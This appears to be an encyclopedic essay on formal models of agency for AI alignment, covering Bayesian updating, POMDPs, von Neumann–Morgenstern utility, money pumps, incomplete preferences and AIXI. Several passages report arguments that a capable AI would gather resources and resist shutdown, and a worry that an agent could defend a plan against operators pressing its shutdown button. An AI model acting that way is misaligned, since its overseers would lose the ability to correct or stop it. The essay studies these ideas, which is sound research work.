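# Deconfusing Agency: Formal Models of Coherent Agents and Their Place in AI Alignment

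## What an agent is, and why study agents before their goals

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it has observed, in a way that people can describe as pursuing a goal. Chess programs, delivery robots and people all fit this description. The formal study of agents looks for what such systems have in common regardless of their goals: how they should learn from evidence, how they should weigh one action against another, and when they can be expected to succeed in unfamiliar surroundings. AI alignment is the field concerned with whether an AI system's goals and conduct are those its makers or humanity would want. Some alignment researchers regard the study of agents as groundwork, because they want to know what an agent is before they ask how to give one a good goal.

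### The rewired thermostat

A thermostat wired to a heater can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Every minute it reads the room's temperature, then switches its output on if the reading is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. The *environment* is whatever receives the agent's actions and returns its observations, which here means the room, the heater and the weather outside. The *history* is the full record of observations and actions so far, such as 17 degrees, on, 18 degrees, on, 19 degrees. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, for every history that could arise. The thermostat's policy is very simple because it depends only on the latest reading.

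The thermostat's *goal* is a room at 20 degrees. To do arithmetic with a goal, theorists usually replace it with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each way things could go, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Here, the utility of a day is the number of hours the room stays within a degree of 20. An observer can use this number to score the thermostat's behaviour without assuming that anything in its machinery corresponds to the number.

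Now suppose an electrician connects the wire to an air conditioner instead. As Levine (2026) describes in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, the temperature drops, the thermostat keeps the air conditioner on, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat's policy hasn't changed, since each reading leads to the same switch position as before, but the device now cools the room it was designed to warm.

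A different controller could keep working after such rewirings. It switches its output on for a minute, detects a fall in temperature, and from then on runs the output only when the room is too warm. To do this it needs a *world model*, information from which it can predict how the environment will respond to each action. The ordinary thermostat has no world model, so it works only while its wiring stays the same.

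Even the clever controller cannot heat a room with an air conditioner. In January the best it can do is leave the machine off. For this reason theorists often score an agent by its *regret*, the gap between what it achieves and what the best policy would have achieved in the same environment. Suppose that on a spring day the thermostat, attached to its heater, gets 24 good hours out of 24, so its regret is zero. Attached to the air conditioner it gets 1 good hour, while the best policy, which lets the afternoon sun warm the room, gets 15. The regret is 14 hours, and the 9 hours that no policy could have saved do not count against it. A controller that has to discover its own wiring will lose a few minutes doing so, so it has some regret too. Much of the theory of learning agents consists of bounds on how large this regret can grow.

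People disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. A well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sorts agents into five kinds of increasing sophistication, and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the thermostat as a standard example from that scheme. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) excludes the thermostat because it merely reacts and has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses a still stricter definition that requires memory that persists across interactions, which rules out a language model that keeps no state between them. Levine treats agency as a matter of degree, with the thermostat near the bottom, a chess engine higher up, and above it a human being who can revise goals and pursue them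 for decades. The definitions above hardly depend on who is right, because policy and regret make sense for a thermostat as well as for a person. The disagreement starts to matter when someone wants to distinguish agents from everything else.

### Learning which wire is which

The clever controller must infer from temperature readings whether it is wired to a heater or an air conditioner, and the standard tool is Bayes's rule. Suppose it starts by giving each possibility a probability of one half. It switches its output on for a minute, and the reading rises. With a heater, the reading rises in 85 trials out of 100 and falls in the other 15 because of draughts. With an air conditioner, it rises in 15 and falls in 85.

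Imagine 200 such controllers, half of them on heaters. A rise turns up for 85 of the heater group and 15 of the air-conditioner group. Of the 100 controllers that register a rise, then, 85 have a heater, and the probability of a heater should go from 0.5 to 0.85. Bayes's rule is this piece of counting in general form:

P(heater | rise) = P(rise | heater) × P(heater) / P(rise)

Here that is 0.85 × 0.5, divided by 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5, which equals 0.85. After a second rise, the same calculation starts from 0.85 and gives about 0.97. A fall instead of a second rise would bring the probability back to 0.5. The result also depends on the starting probability. If the landlord had sworn that the wire led to an air conditioner, and the controller had started with a probability of only 0.01 for the heater, one rise would have increased it to roughly 0.05.

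The 85-to-15 odds come from the tiger problem, a classroom example in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a large reward behind the other. The agent can listen, for a small penalty, and will hear the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. It must decide when to stop listening and open a door.

The controller faces the same decision, and a few more invented numbers show how to settle it. Suppose it must commit for the day to one of two policies. The heater policy yields 24 good hours if there really is a heater and 1 if there is not. The air-conditioner policy yields 15 good hours with an air conditioner and 3 with a heater. The *expected utility* of a choice is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by the probability the agent gives each. With even odds, the heater policy has an expected utility of 12.5 hours and the air-conditioner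 policy 9, so without a test the controller should gamble on the heater. If it tests first, a rise leaves it with the heater policy at 20.55 expected hours, and a fall leaves it with the air-conditioner policy at 13.2. Both readings are equally likely beforehand, which makes the average about 16.9. One minute of testing is worth more than four hours of comfort, although the test does nothing in itself to make the room comfortable. (Why an agent should average in this way at all is the subject of theorems that go back to 1944.)

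### Acting in a world one cannot fully see

The usual formal model that combines these elements is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Engineers had the general idea by the 1960s, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for it from operations research into artificial intelligence. In Levine's notation, the world at step t is in a state zₜ that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation xₜ, which gives noisy and incomplete information about the state, and chooses an action aₜ. The world then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and chance. "Markov" means that, given the present state, earlier states and actions make no difference to what happens next.

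For the controller, the hidden state consists of the true temperature and the wiring. Including the wiring is useful because, as Levine points out, an agent that is unsure how its world works can treat those unknown workings as part of the hidden state and learn them the same way it learns the rest.

The world model has two components. One, p, says how likely the various starting states are and which observations each state tends to produce. The other, T, gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Write hₜ for the history up to the observation xₜ, and π(a | h) for the probability that the policy selects action a after history h. The world model and the policy together then fix the probability of any complete course of events τ:

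Q(τ) = p(z₁) · ∏ p(xₜ | zₜ) π(aₜ | hₜ) · ∏ T(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

From left to right, these are the probabilities of the starting state, each observation and action along the way, and each change in the world. By the agent's own standards, the best policy is the one that maximizes the average utility u(τ) under Q.

The agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible hidden state. To update it, the agent first predicts where its last action has probably taken the world (a minute of heating should have raised the temperature a little), then applies Bayes's rule to the new observation. If utility adds up from step to step, the current belief contains everything in the history that bears on the next choice, so the agent can choose using its belief instead of the full history. With only two possible readings and two actions, there are 524,288 different histories containing ten readings, and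 a policy based on histories would have to specify an action for each. Even with beliefs, exact solutions are feasible only for small problems, and Levine considers the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the whole framework.

A second weakness would remain even with unlimited computing power: Bayes's rule only moves probability among hypotheses that the agent already has. Suppose the electrician has installed a relay that switches between heater and air conditioner every minute, and no draughts interfere, so the readings alternately rise and fall. If the controller's only two hypotheses are "always a heater" and "always an air conditioner", its probability for "always a heater" will alternate between 0.5 and 0.85 for as long as it runs. More data does not help, because neither hypothesis describes the relay.

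*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and many guarantees for Bayesian agents depend on it. In Levine's more everyday example of an inaccurate world model, a drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the delivery address. Realizability is a strong assumption because an agent much smaller than the world around it is unlikely to have the exact truth among its hypotheses.

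### Competence is one question, the goal another

Levine observes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. The arithmetic in the last few pages would be the same for both, including the belief updates and the definition of regret, and a drone that was excellent at delivering bombs would have very little regret. So it makes sense to separate the question of what makes any system a competent and consistent agent from whether its goal is good.

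Soares and Fallenstein (2014), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems smarter than people, built a research programme on that separation in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that an agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes they are bound to make. Work on the first question became known as *highly reliable agent designs*. MIRI announced the programme in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) and only began calling it "agent foundations" in 2016, to distinguish it from another agenda it was starting.

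Researchers who study competence before goals argue that a good goal is of little use in a system that may fail to pursue it in situations its designers never imagined, and that no amount of testing can cover those situations. They also think people still lack the concepts to state the problem properly, so they propose *deconfusion*, research meant to let people think about a topic without talking nonsense, whether or not it yields a usable method. Critics have disputed the value of working in this order since at least 2016.

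### Building an agent and predicting one

Some people want a theory of agents to help them build an agent they understand, while others want it to help them predict an agent that somebody else has built. In the thermostat example, a builder designs a controller that provably performs as well as possible under either wiring, and a predictor works out what a sealed thermostat of unknown make will do after the electrician's visit.

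Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, credit the distinction to the MIRI researcher Abram Demski and put it in logical form. Let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how the advanced AI system x will act. Building requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one x, while predicting requires a theory that makes it true for every x, including systems produced by a training process whose results nobody can read. Rice and Manheim conclude that prediction is much more demanding. A commenter on the essay *We are confused about agency* makes a similar point, that programmers can write programs they can verify but cannot verify an arbitrary program.

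John Wentworth had drawn a similar distinction in 2019, in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, but focused more on how it changes the mathematics. A designer looks for existence proofs, which show that at least one system has certain desirable properties. Someone describing existing agents needs results about all systems of a kind, and will accept weaker properties as long as real agents have them. His example is logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Wentworth called it a major step forward for designing agents, but it doesn't help much with describing bacteria or cats, which probably don't contain logical inductors. Humans are existing agents too, and he expected that an AI would need a descriptive theory to work out what they want.

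In *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (2023), Matt MacDermott doubts Rice and Manheim's view that predicting agents is just a harder version of building them. He argues that designing a perfect chess algorithm and summarising how an arbitrary algorithm plays are different jobs, and that one could attempt the summary without even knowing the rules. He seems to be right in practice, since a rough forecast of what a system will do isn't enough to build it from, and a design for an ideal agent may be of little use for understanding the agents that exist. Rice and Manheim's logic still holds if both tasks need the same kind of theory, because a theory that covers every system covers any particular one. MacDermott also thought that the hope of constructing an aligned AI by hand from theory had faded because ordinary AI development was moving too fast. To the extent that he is right, descriptive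 work, which aims at prediction, has become more urgent than the normative work of design. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Alex Altair mentions a further aim that fits neither kind of work neatly, which is finding out how to design agents that are safe or limited in principle.

The mathematics of agents predates these debates. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published axioms for consistent preference that lead to expected utility. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in 1964, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an ideal agent, AIXI, which is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. From about 2010 researchers at MIRI and elsewhere studied what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it acts on, and from 2012 they also studied agents that must reason about their own reasoning. The 2014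 agenda collected many of these problems, and the dispute over whether solving them would help alignment ran from 2016 to 2022. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a programme that tries to do without realizability. Other theorists have looked since 2018 for ways to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour. A line of theorems that began in 1970 concerns what a system must contain if it succeeds at many tasks. Since 2024 researchers have argued over whether anyone can understand agency without running experiments.

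## From consistent choices to expected utility, 1944 onward

The controller with the unknown wiring chose between its two policies by comparing their average good hours, weighted by probability. If it had judged each policy by its worst day, it would have picked the air-conditioner policy, which yields at least 3 good hours, over the heater policy, which may yield only 1. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an argument for averaging that starts only from the consistency of an agent's preferences.

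### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A *lottery* assigns a probability to each of a finite list of outcomes, and the agent in the theorem compares lotteries. Write L ≽ M if it likes L at least as much as M, and L ≻ M if it likes L strictly more. If both L ≽ M and M ≽ L, the agent is indifferent. The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. There are four axioms:

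- Completeness: for any L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare everything with everything.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: if L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M and M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N. Nothing is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

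An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where ω runs over the outcomes and L(ω) is the probability of ω under L. The two sums are the expected utilities of the lotteries.

This follows from comparing every outcome with lotteries between the best and the worst. Suppose the best outcome is a room that is warm all day and the worst is a room that is cold all day. By independence, a lottery between these two gets better as the chance of the warm day rises. A room that is warm only in the evening falls in between. The agent prefers the warm evening to a lottery with a tiny chance of the warm day, but prefers a lottery with a near-certain warm day to the warm evening. By continuity, the preference cannot flip suddenly as the chance rises, so at some chance in between the agent prefers neither. By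 completeness, it is then indifferent. If this happens at 0.7, the warm evening has utility 0.7, on a scale where the warm day has utility 1 and the cold day has utility 0.

Independence also lets the agent replace an outcome inside a lottery with anything it likes equally. Even odds of a warm evening or a cold day are therefore worth the same to the agent as a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of the warm day, so it should trade them for a 0.4 chance of the warm day. Any lottery reduces this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a bigger chance, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

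The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends is arbitrary, like the fixed points of a thermometer, so au + b describes the same agent as u for any positive a. Utility need not be proportional to hours of comfort, because an agent that dreads a cold day may accept fewer comfortable hours on average to avoid one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His agent chooses among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, without being told the odds. If it would rather bet that the wire leads to a heater than bet, for the same prize, that it leads to an air conditioner, it considers the heater more likely. To turn this into a number, imagine a raffle with 100 tickets and an agent that doesn't care which one it holds. If it is indifferent between betting on the heater and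 holding 85 of the tickets, with the same prize either way, its probability for the heater is 0.85. Under Savage's axioms, one probability function and one utility function together represent all such preferences.

### Money pumps

These theorems describe agents that obey the axioms but do not explain why an agent should obey them. The usual argument is that an agent that violates them can lose money and get nothing in return.

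Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit to exchange any of these for the one it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers it C, then B, then A, and it pays one unit for each exchange. It now has A again but only 7 units, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, makes the same argument with pizza toppings and a penny. Although another person ends up with the penny, Yudkowsky points out that it can also stand for the time it takes to move the slices around, which nobody gets back. He calls going in circles a *dominated strategy* because another available strategy would have been better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

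There is also a money pump for violations of independence, based on choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the player must win a coin toss beforehand, so by independence the answers should match. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects between the certain million and the 90% gamble, and a coin toss that decides whether the player gets to play at all. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. After winning the toss, the player prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. A consistent player would decide whether the extra $4 million is worth at least a ninth as much as the first million, and answer both questions accordingly.

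Inconsistent beliefs can be exploited in a similar way. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7 will value a bet that returns 0.8 apples whether the coin lands heads or tails at 1.04 apples. They will give up a whole apple for it and be certain to lose 0.2 apples.

### From exploitable agents to capable machines

In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed deriving the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms, and applied the result to AI systems that improve themselves. He argued that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can lose things it values without getting anything in return. A sufficiently capable AI would not let that happen, so it would behave like an expected utility maximizer. People who accept this argument often add that such an AI will probably gather resources and resist being shut down,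 because both help with almost any goal.

Yudkowsky's version has more qualifications. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that a machine much smarter than its human observers would still look coherent to them because they couldn't spot its remaining inconsistencies. He also says his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs, and he recommends expected utility as an "interim answer" to how an advanced machine might look from outside.

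Levine offers a version based on selection, in which competition weeds out agents that pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started, whether or not anyone designed the survivors to maximize anything. He also notes that reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train AI agents, scores actions with an explicit numerical reward. But a system trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal, so the utility function that describes it may differ from the reward its trainers specified.

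### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the conclusion of this argument is nearly empty. For any policy, one can define a utility function that gives the agent one point each time it takes the action the policy prescribes for the history so far, and nothing otherwise. (If a wrong move could prolong the agent's life, the function must also give no points after the first wrong move, or disobeying once might earn a higher total.) A thermostat maximizes a utility function of this kind, and so does a robot that only twitches. Knowing that a system maximizes some utility function is therefore not enough to tell whether it has goals in the ordinary sense, let alone dangerous ones.

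The construction works because the utility function covers whole histories. Even the agent that traded in a circle can be described as maximizing utility, because "A, after three trades" is a different outcome from "A, before any trades", and the agent may like trading.

Suppose instead that utility may depend only on what the agent holds at the time, meaning the item and the money. Its three trades then require

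u(A, 7) > u(B, 8) > u(C, 9) > u(A, 10),

so it must like having A and 7 units more than having A and 10. That is impossible if it wants money at all. This is the standard reply to Shah: a utility function over a restricted kind of outcome, such as states of the world or the resources an agent controls, does rule some behaviour out, and this was the kind that people like Yudkowsky had in mind.

The reply is correct, but it relies heavily on the restriction, which none of the theorems supplies. A separate argument is needed to show that a given AI will care about states of the world and not about, say, which actions it takes along the way. Shah thinks there are good arguments for this. People want systems that get things done, and training that grades results will tend to penalize a system for going in circles. These claims about engineers and training methods could be false of a particular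 system. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended an intermediate view that the arguments identify a pressure towards goal-directedness. This view is easier to defend than the claim that goal-directedness is certain, but the strength of the pressure still depends on the system and its surroundings.

### Preferences with gaps

Shah accepted that a sufficiently capable agent would look like an expected utility maximizer and asked what followed. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that no one had shown this. He found that none of the results AI safety writers had cited implies that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk a dominated strategy. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments, like the one about the apples, do involve them but restrict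 only an agent's beliefs. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. Under it, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

An agent that has to choose between two options can still violate completeness, because it may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Thornley tests for this by slightly sweetening one of the options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent it. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with the dollar, and B the album. If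 having no preference meant having equal utility, B would have the same utility as both A and A+, but A+ must have a higher utility than A.

An agent with this gap seems easy to exploit. It starts with A+. A trader offers B for A+, and since the agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, it may accept. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has the egg without the dollar, when it could have kept both.

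But unlike the agent with cyclic preferences, this one never had to accept a trade, because its preferences equally allowed it to keep what it held at every step. So Thornley gives it a rule against choosing anything worse than an option it turned down earlier. After giving up A+ for B, the agent can keep B but cannot swap it for A, because A is worse than A+. This prevents the loss, even though the agent still cannot compare the album with either version of the egg.

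Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A+ to choose later between X and Y, and the rule forbids X because X is worse than A+. Taking Y would go against the agent's preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than A+, and an agent that looks ahead wouldn't have given up A+ for a choice between two worse options.

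Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro, who overlooked completeness. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson did give a money pump for completeness in a 2022 book, along with pumps for the other three axioms, but Thornley's rule blocks pumps of that kind. The other three pumps assume complete preferences, so they can't be used against an agent whose preferences have gaps.

Shah answered in the comments that coherence theorems do exist, and proved a small one. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no round trip makes a profit for whoever collects the payments. If the agent would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand money to move from the third back to the first. Shah himself pointed out that the set-up implicitly assumes completeness, because the function has a value for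 every pair of worlds. Thornley replied that the result excludes cycles without establishing full transitivity. By the end they agreed on the mathematics but disagreed over whether earlier authors had made an error or had only left an assumption unstated. I think Thornley has the stronger case where AI is concerned, because a designer might want to drop that assumption.

### Whether the gaps last

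Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extended Thornley's rule to much more complicated decisions. He calls an agent *invulnerable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never chooses one when it isn't forced to. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans. It may pick any plan it now finds acceptable, unless that plan was strictly worse at an earlier point than another plan it now finds acceptable. Petersen proved that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards from its last choice to its first is invulnerable, even when chance events intervene. Its preferences don't have to be fully transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

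Another worry is that the rule gradually removes the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the agent with the album has given up A+, it will refuse A every time, and an observer who saw only these refusals would conclude that it prefers B to A. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and argues that it is harmless if the agent knows what decisions lie ahead. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. Its destination is then predictable, but it still does not prefer hay to water.

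Some real trammelling occurs when unexpected options can turn up, but Petersen proved a limit on it. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. Its choice then always remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. In the example, the eggs form one class and the album another, so the choice between A+ and B stays open however many trades the agent makes.

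John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, had argued that an agent with gaps has a reason to get rid of them. They picture such an agent as a committee of two people who share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both like it better. Their utilities are:

| Member | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
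| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, David vetoes it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, though, so they sign a contract before any offers arrive. Under the contract, John gives up his veto on the first trade with some probability, and David gives up his on the second with some other probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom some of the time, so both gain on average. If both give up their vetoes, the committee ranks all five toppings and behaves like a single utility maximizer.

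Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points themselves. The two members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign, and they must agree about which offers are likely to come. The example doesn't conflict with Petersen's theorems, because the committee loses out by following a fixed rule for accepting offers, while an agent that compared whole plans could choose the contract as its plan.

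That possibility bothered Wentworth. He objected to Petersen's result that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete, so all the trammelling happens at once. This matters because Thornley wants to use preference gaps to make AI systems safer. If a system has no preference between outcomes that differ in when people shut it down, it should have no reason to use resources to press its shutdown button or to stop others from pressing it. Wentworth feared that the system would settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button and then defend that plan against its operators.

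Petersen answered that what matters is the agent's attitude when it considers interfering with the button, and that a gap in its preferences at that point leaves it no reason to shift the odds either way. Further conditions in Thornley's proposal are meant to govern what it does afterwards. The discussion produced a sharper test, which is whether an agent can refuse to give anything up to influence the button and still work hard for better results whether or not the button is pressed. Petersen thought his theorems gave grounds for optimism, but he had not yet worked out how an agent that met all of Thornley's conditions would behave. In 2025 Thornley was still pursuing the project under the name "constructive decision theory", which means using the simple formal conditions of decision theory to design and train artificial agents.

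### Expected utility without completeness

Robert Aumann, a game theorist, had already called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms in 1962, and there is a good deal of mathematics for agents that lack it. Aumann and Frank Anscombe had a simpler version of Savage's theorem, in which the agent can use lotteries with known odds as well as uncertain events. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), removed completeness from their axioms and obtained a whole set of expected utilities in place of one. Roughly speaking, the agent prefers one act to another when every member of the set ranks them that way, and has a gap when the members disagree. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) derives a similar family of utility functions in a quantum setting. (Infra-Bayesian agents, which also reason with sets of probabilities, arose from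 a different problem.)

Gambles are harder to compare when an agent's preferences have gaps. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between either of them and B. One bet pays A+ on heads and B on tails, and another pays B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between what the two bets pay. But the first bet gives even odds of A+ or B, and the second gives even odds of A or B, which looks plainly worse. The principle of stochastic dominance favours the first bet because it compares bets only by the chances of each prize, regardless of which side of the coin brings it. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines how that principle applies to agents with such gaps.

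People also have gaps in their preferences, which affects any machine that tries to learn what they want from their choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person who has two competing utility functions and must choose even when they conflict. The person combines the two into one weighted score, and the choice becomes noisier the more the two disagree. Suppose one option beats another by 1 on both scales. With equal weights, its average lead is 1 and there is no added noise. If it leads by 4 on one scale and trails by 2 on the other, its average lead is still 1, but the person's choices will vary. A machine that fitted a single utility function to those choices could mistake a conflict of values for a mild preference.

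### What coherence arguments now support

An agent with strictly cyclic preferences wastes resources when it acts on them, which is bad for it if it cares about those resources. That part of the argument still holds. An agent with complete preferences over a restricted kind of outcome also has good reason to maximize expected utility. Neither point establishes whether a future AI will have complete preferences, or what they will be about. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) recommends using several models of advanced AI rather than expected utility alone, and suggests that finding out which goals a system is likely to develop sometimes matters more than formalizing how it decides. Researchers have also begun to measure how coherent language models' preferences are, as in *Utility Engineering* (2025).

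The essay *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) moves the question to training and competition. It describes a trading system that copies a profit-seeking trader whenever the trader's next move would be legal, and otherwise makes no trade. This system maximizes a utility function over its actions, and nobody can exploit it as a money pump, but it will not break the law for profit. It is hard to train because profits arrive every day, whereas courts take years to decide what was legal. As a rough upper bound on the training needed, the essay suggests training one agent to pursue profit without limits and then a second to imitate it except where it breaks the rules, which takes about two training runs instead of one. The essay acknowledges that if the first agent is far more capable than people, it may do its damage before anyone has trained the second.

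## The universal agent AIXI and attempts to place it inside its world, 2000 to 2025

Expected utility theory specifies how an agent should choose once it has assigned probabilities to hypotheses, but it does not supply the hypotheses. The controller had hypotheses for only two kinds of wiring, and a relay that alternated between them defeated it. Solomonoff's predictor covers every hypothesis a computer program can express, including the relay, and Hutter's AIXI uses this predictor to choose actions. Much of the later work on AIXI concerns worlds that contain AIXI itself, which its hypotheses leave out.

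### Weighing every program

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, with as much time and memory as it needs. Its programs are strings of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff gave a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 3-bit program has weight 1/8 and a 10-bit program 1/1024. No program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 and can serve as prior probabilities.

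To predict the next symbol of a sequence, the predictor runs every program and drops those whose output disagrees with the symbols so far. Every remaining program has some weight, and shorter programs have more. The predictor then compares the total weight of the programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

A sequence's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of this length, however long the sequence runs. Programs have different lengths on different universal machines, but each machine can run a translator for another's programs, so switching machines changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, contrast this with AIXI, whose behaviour can depend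 entirely on the choice of machine.

### The equation

In April 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory. At each step k of a life of m steps, the agent takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line:

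aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The equation is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program that might be the environment, and U is the universal machine that runs it. Given the actions a₁ to aₘ, the program outputs observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce exactly this series of observations and rewards in response to exactly these actions. The series includes everything that has already happened, so a program that got the past wrong contributes nothing. This is the only way AIXI learns.
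- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- Each Σ further left averages over what the agent might observe next, and each max picks the best action given what it will have observed by then. They alternate because the agent will know the result of one action before it chooses the next.
- arg max returns the best action for the present step rather than that action's value.

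The programs are deterministic, but AIXI can handle noise as well, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

### Three programs and three minutes

Suppose the controller lives for three minutes and earns a reward of 1 for every minute in which its output is off. A minute with the output on earns 2 if it heats the room and 0 if it cools it. Real programs would be far longer and there would be infinitely many, but three are enough to follow the calculation:

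| Program | Length | Weight | Rewards for "on" in minutes 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Heater | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Relay | 4 bits | 1/16 | 2, 0, 2 |

If the controller leaves its output off throughout, it earns 3 under each program. The weights sum to 7/16, so the weighted total is 3 × 7/16, or about 1.31.

Suppose the controller begins with "on". If the reward is 0, only the air conditioner remains possible, so the controller switches off for the last two minutes and earns a total of 2. If the reward is 2, the heater and the relay remain possible, and the heater is twice as probable. Staying on in the second minute then earns 4/3 on average, compared with 1 for switching off, and "on" earns 2 in the third minute under both programs. The totals are 2 with an air conditioner, 6 with a heater and 4 with a relay. Their weighted sum is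 2/4 + 6/8 + 4/16 = 1.5, so AIXI begins with "on".

It does this even though the air conditioner is the most probable hypothesis. With a lifetime of only one minute, AIXI would leave the output off, and with two minutes the choices would tie. A third minute gives it time to benefit from what it learns, so the equation produces some exploration without a separate rule for it.

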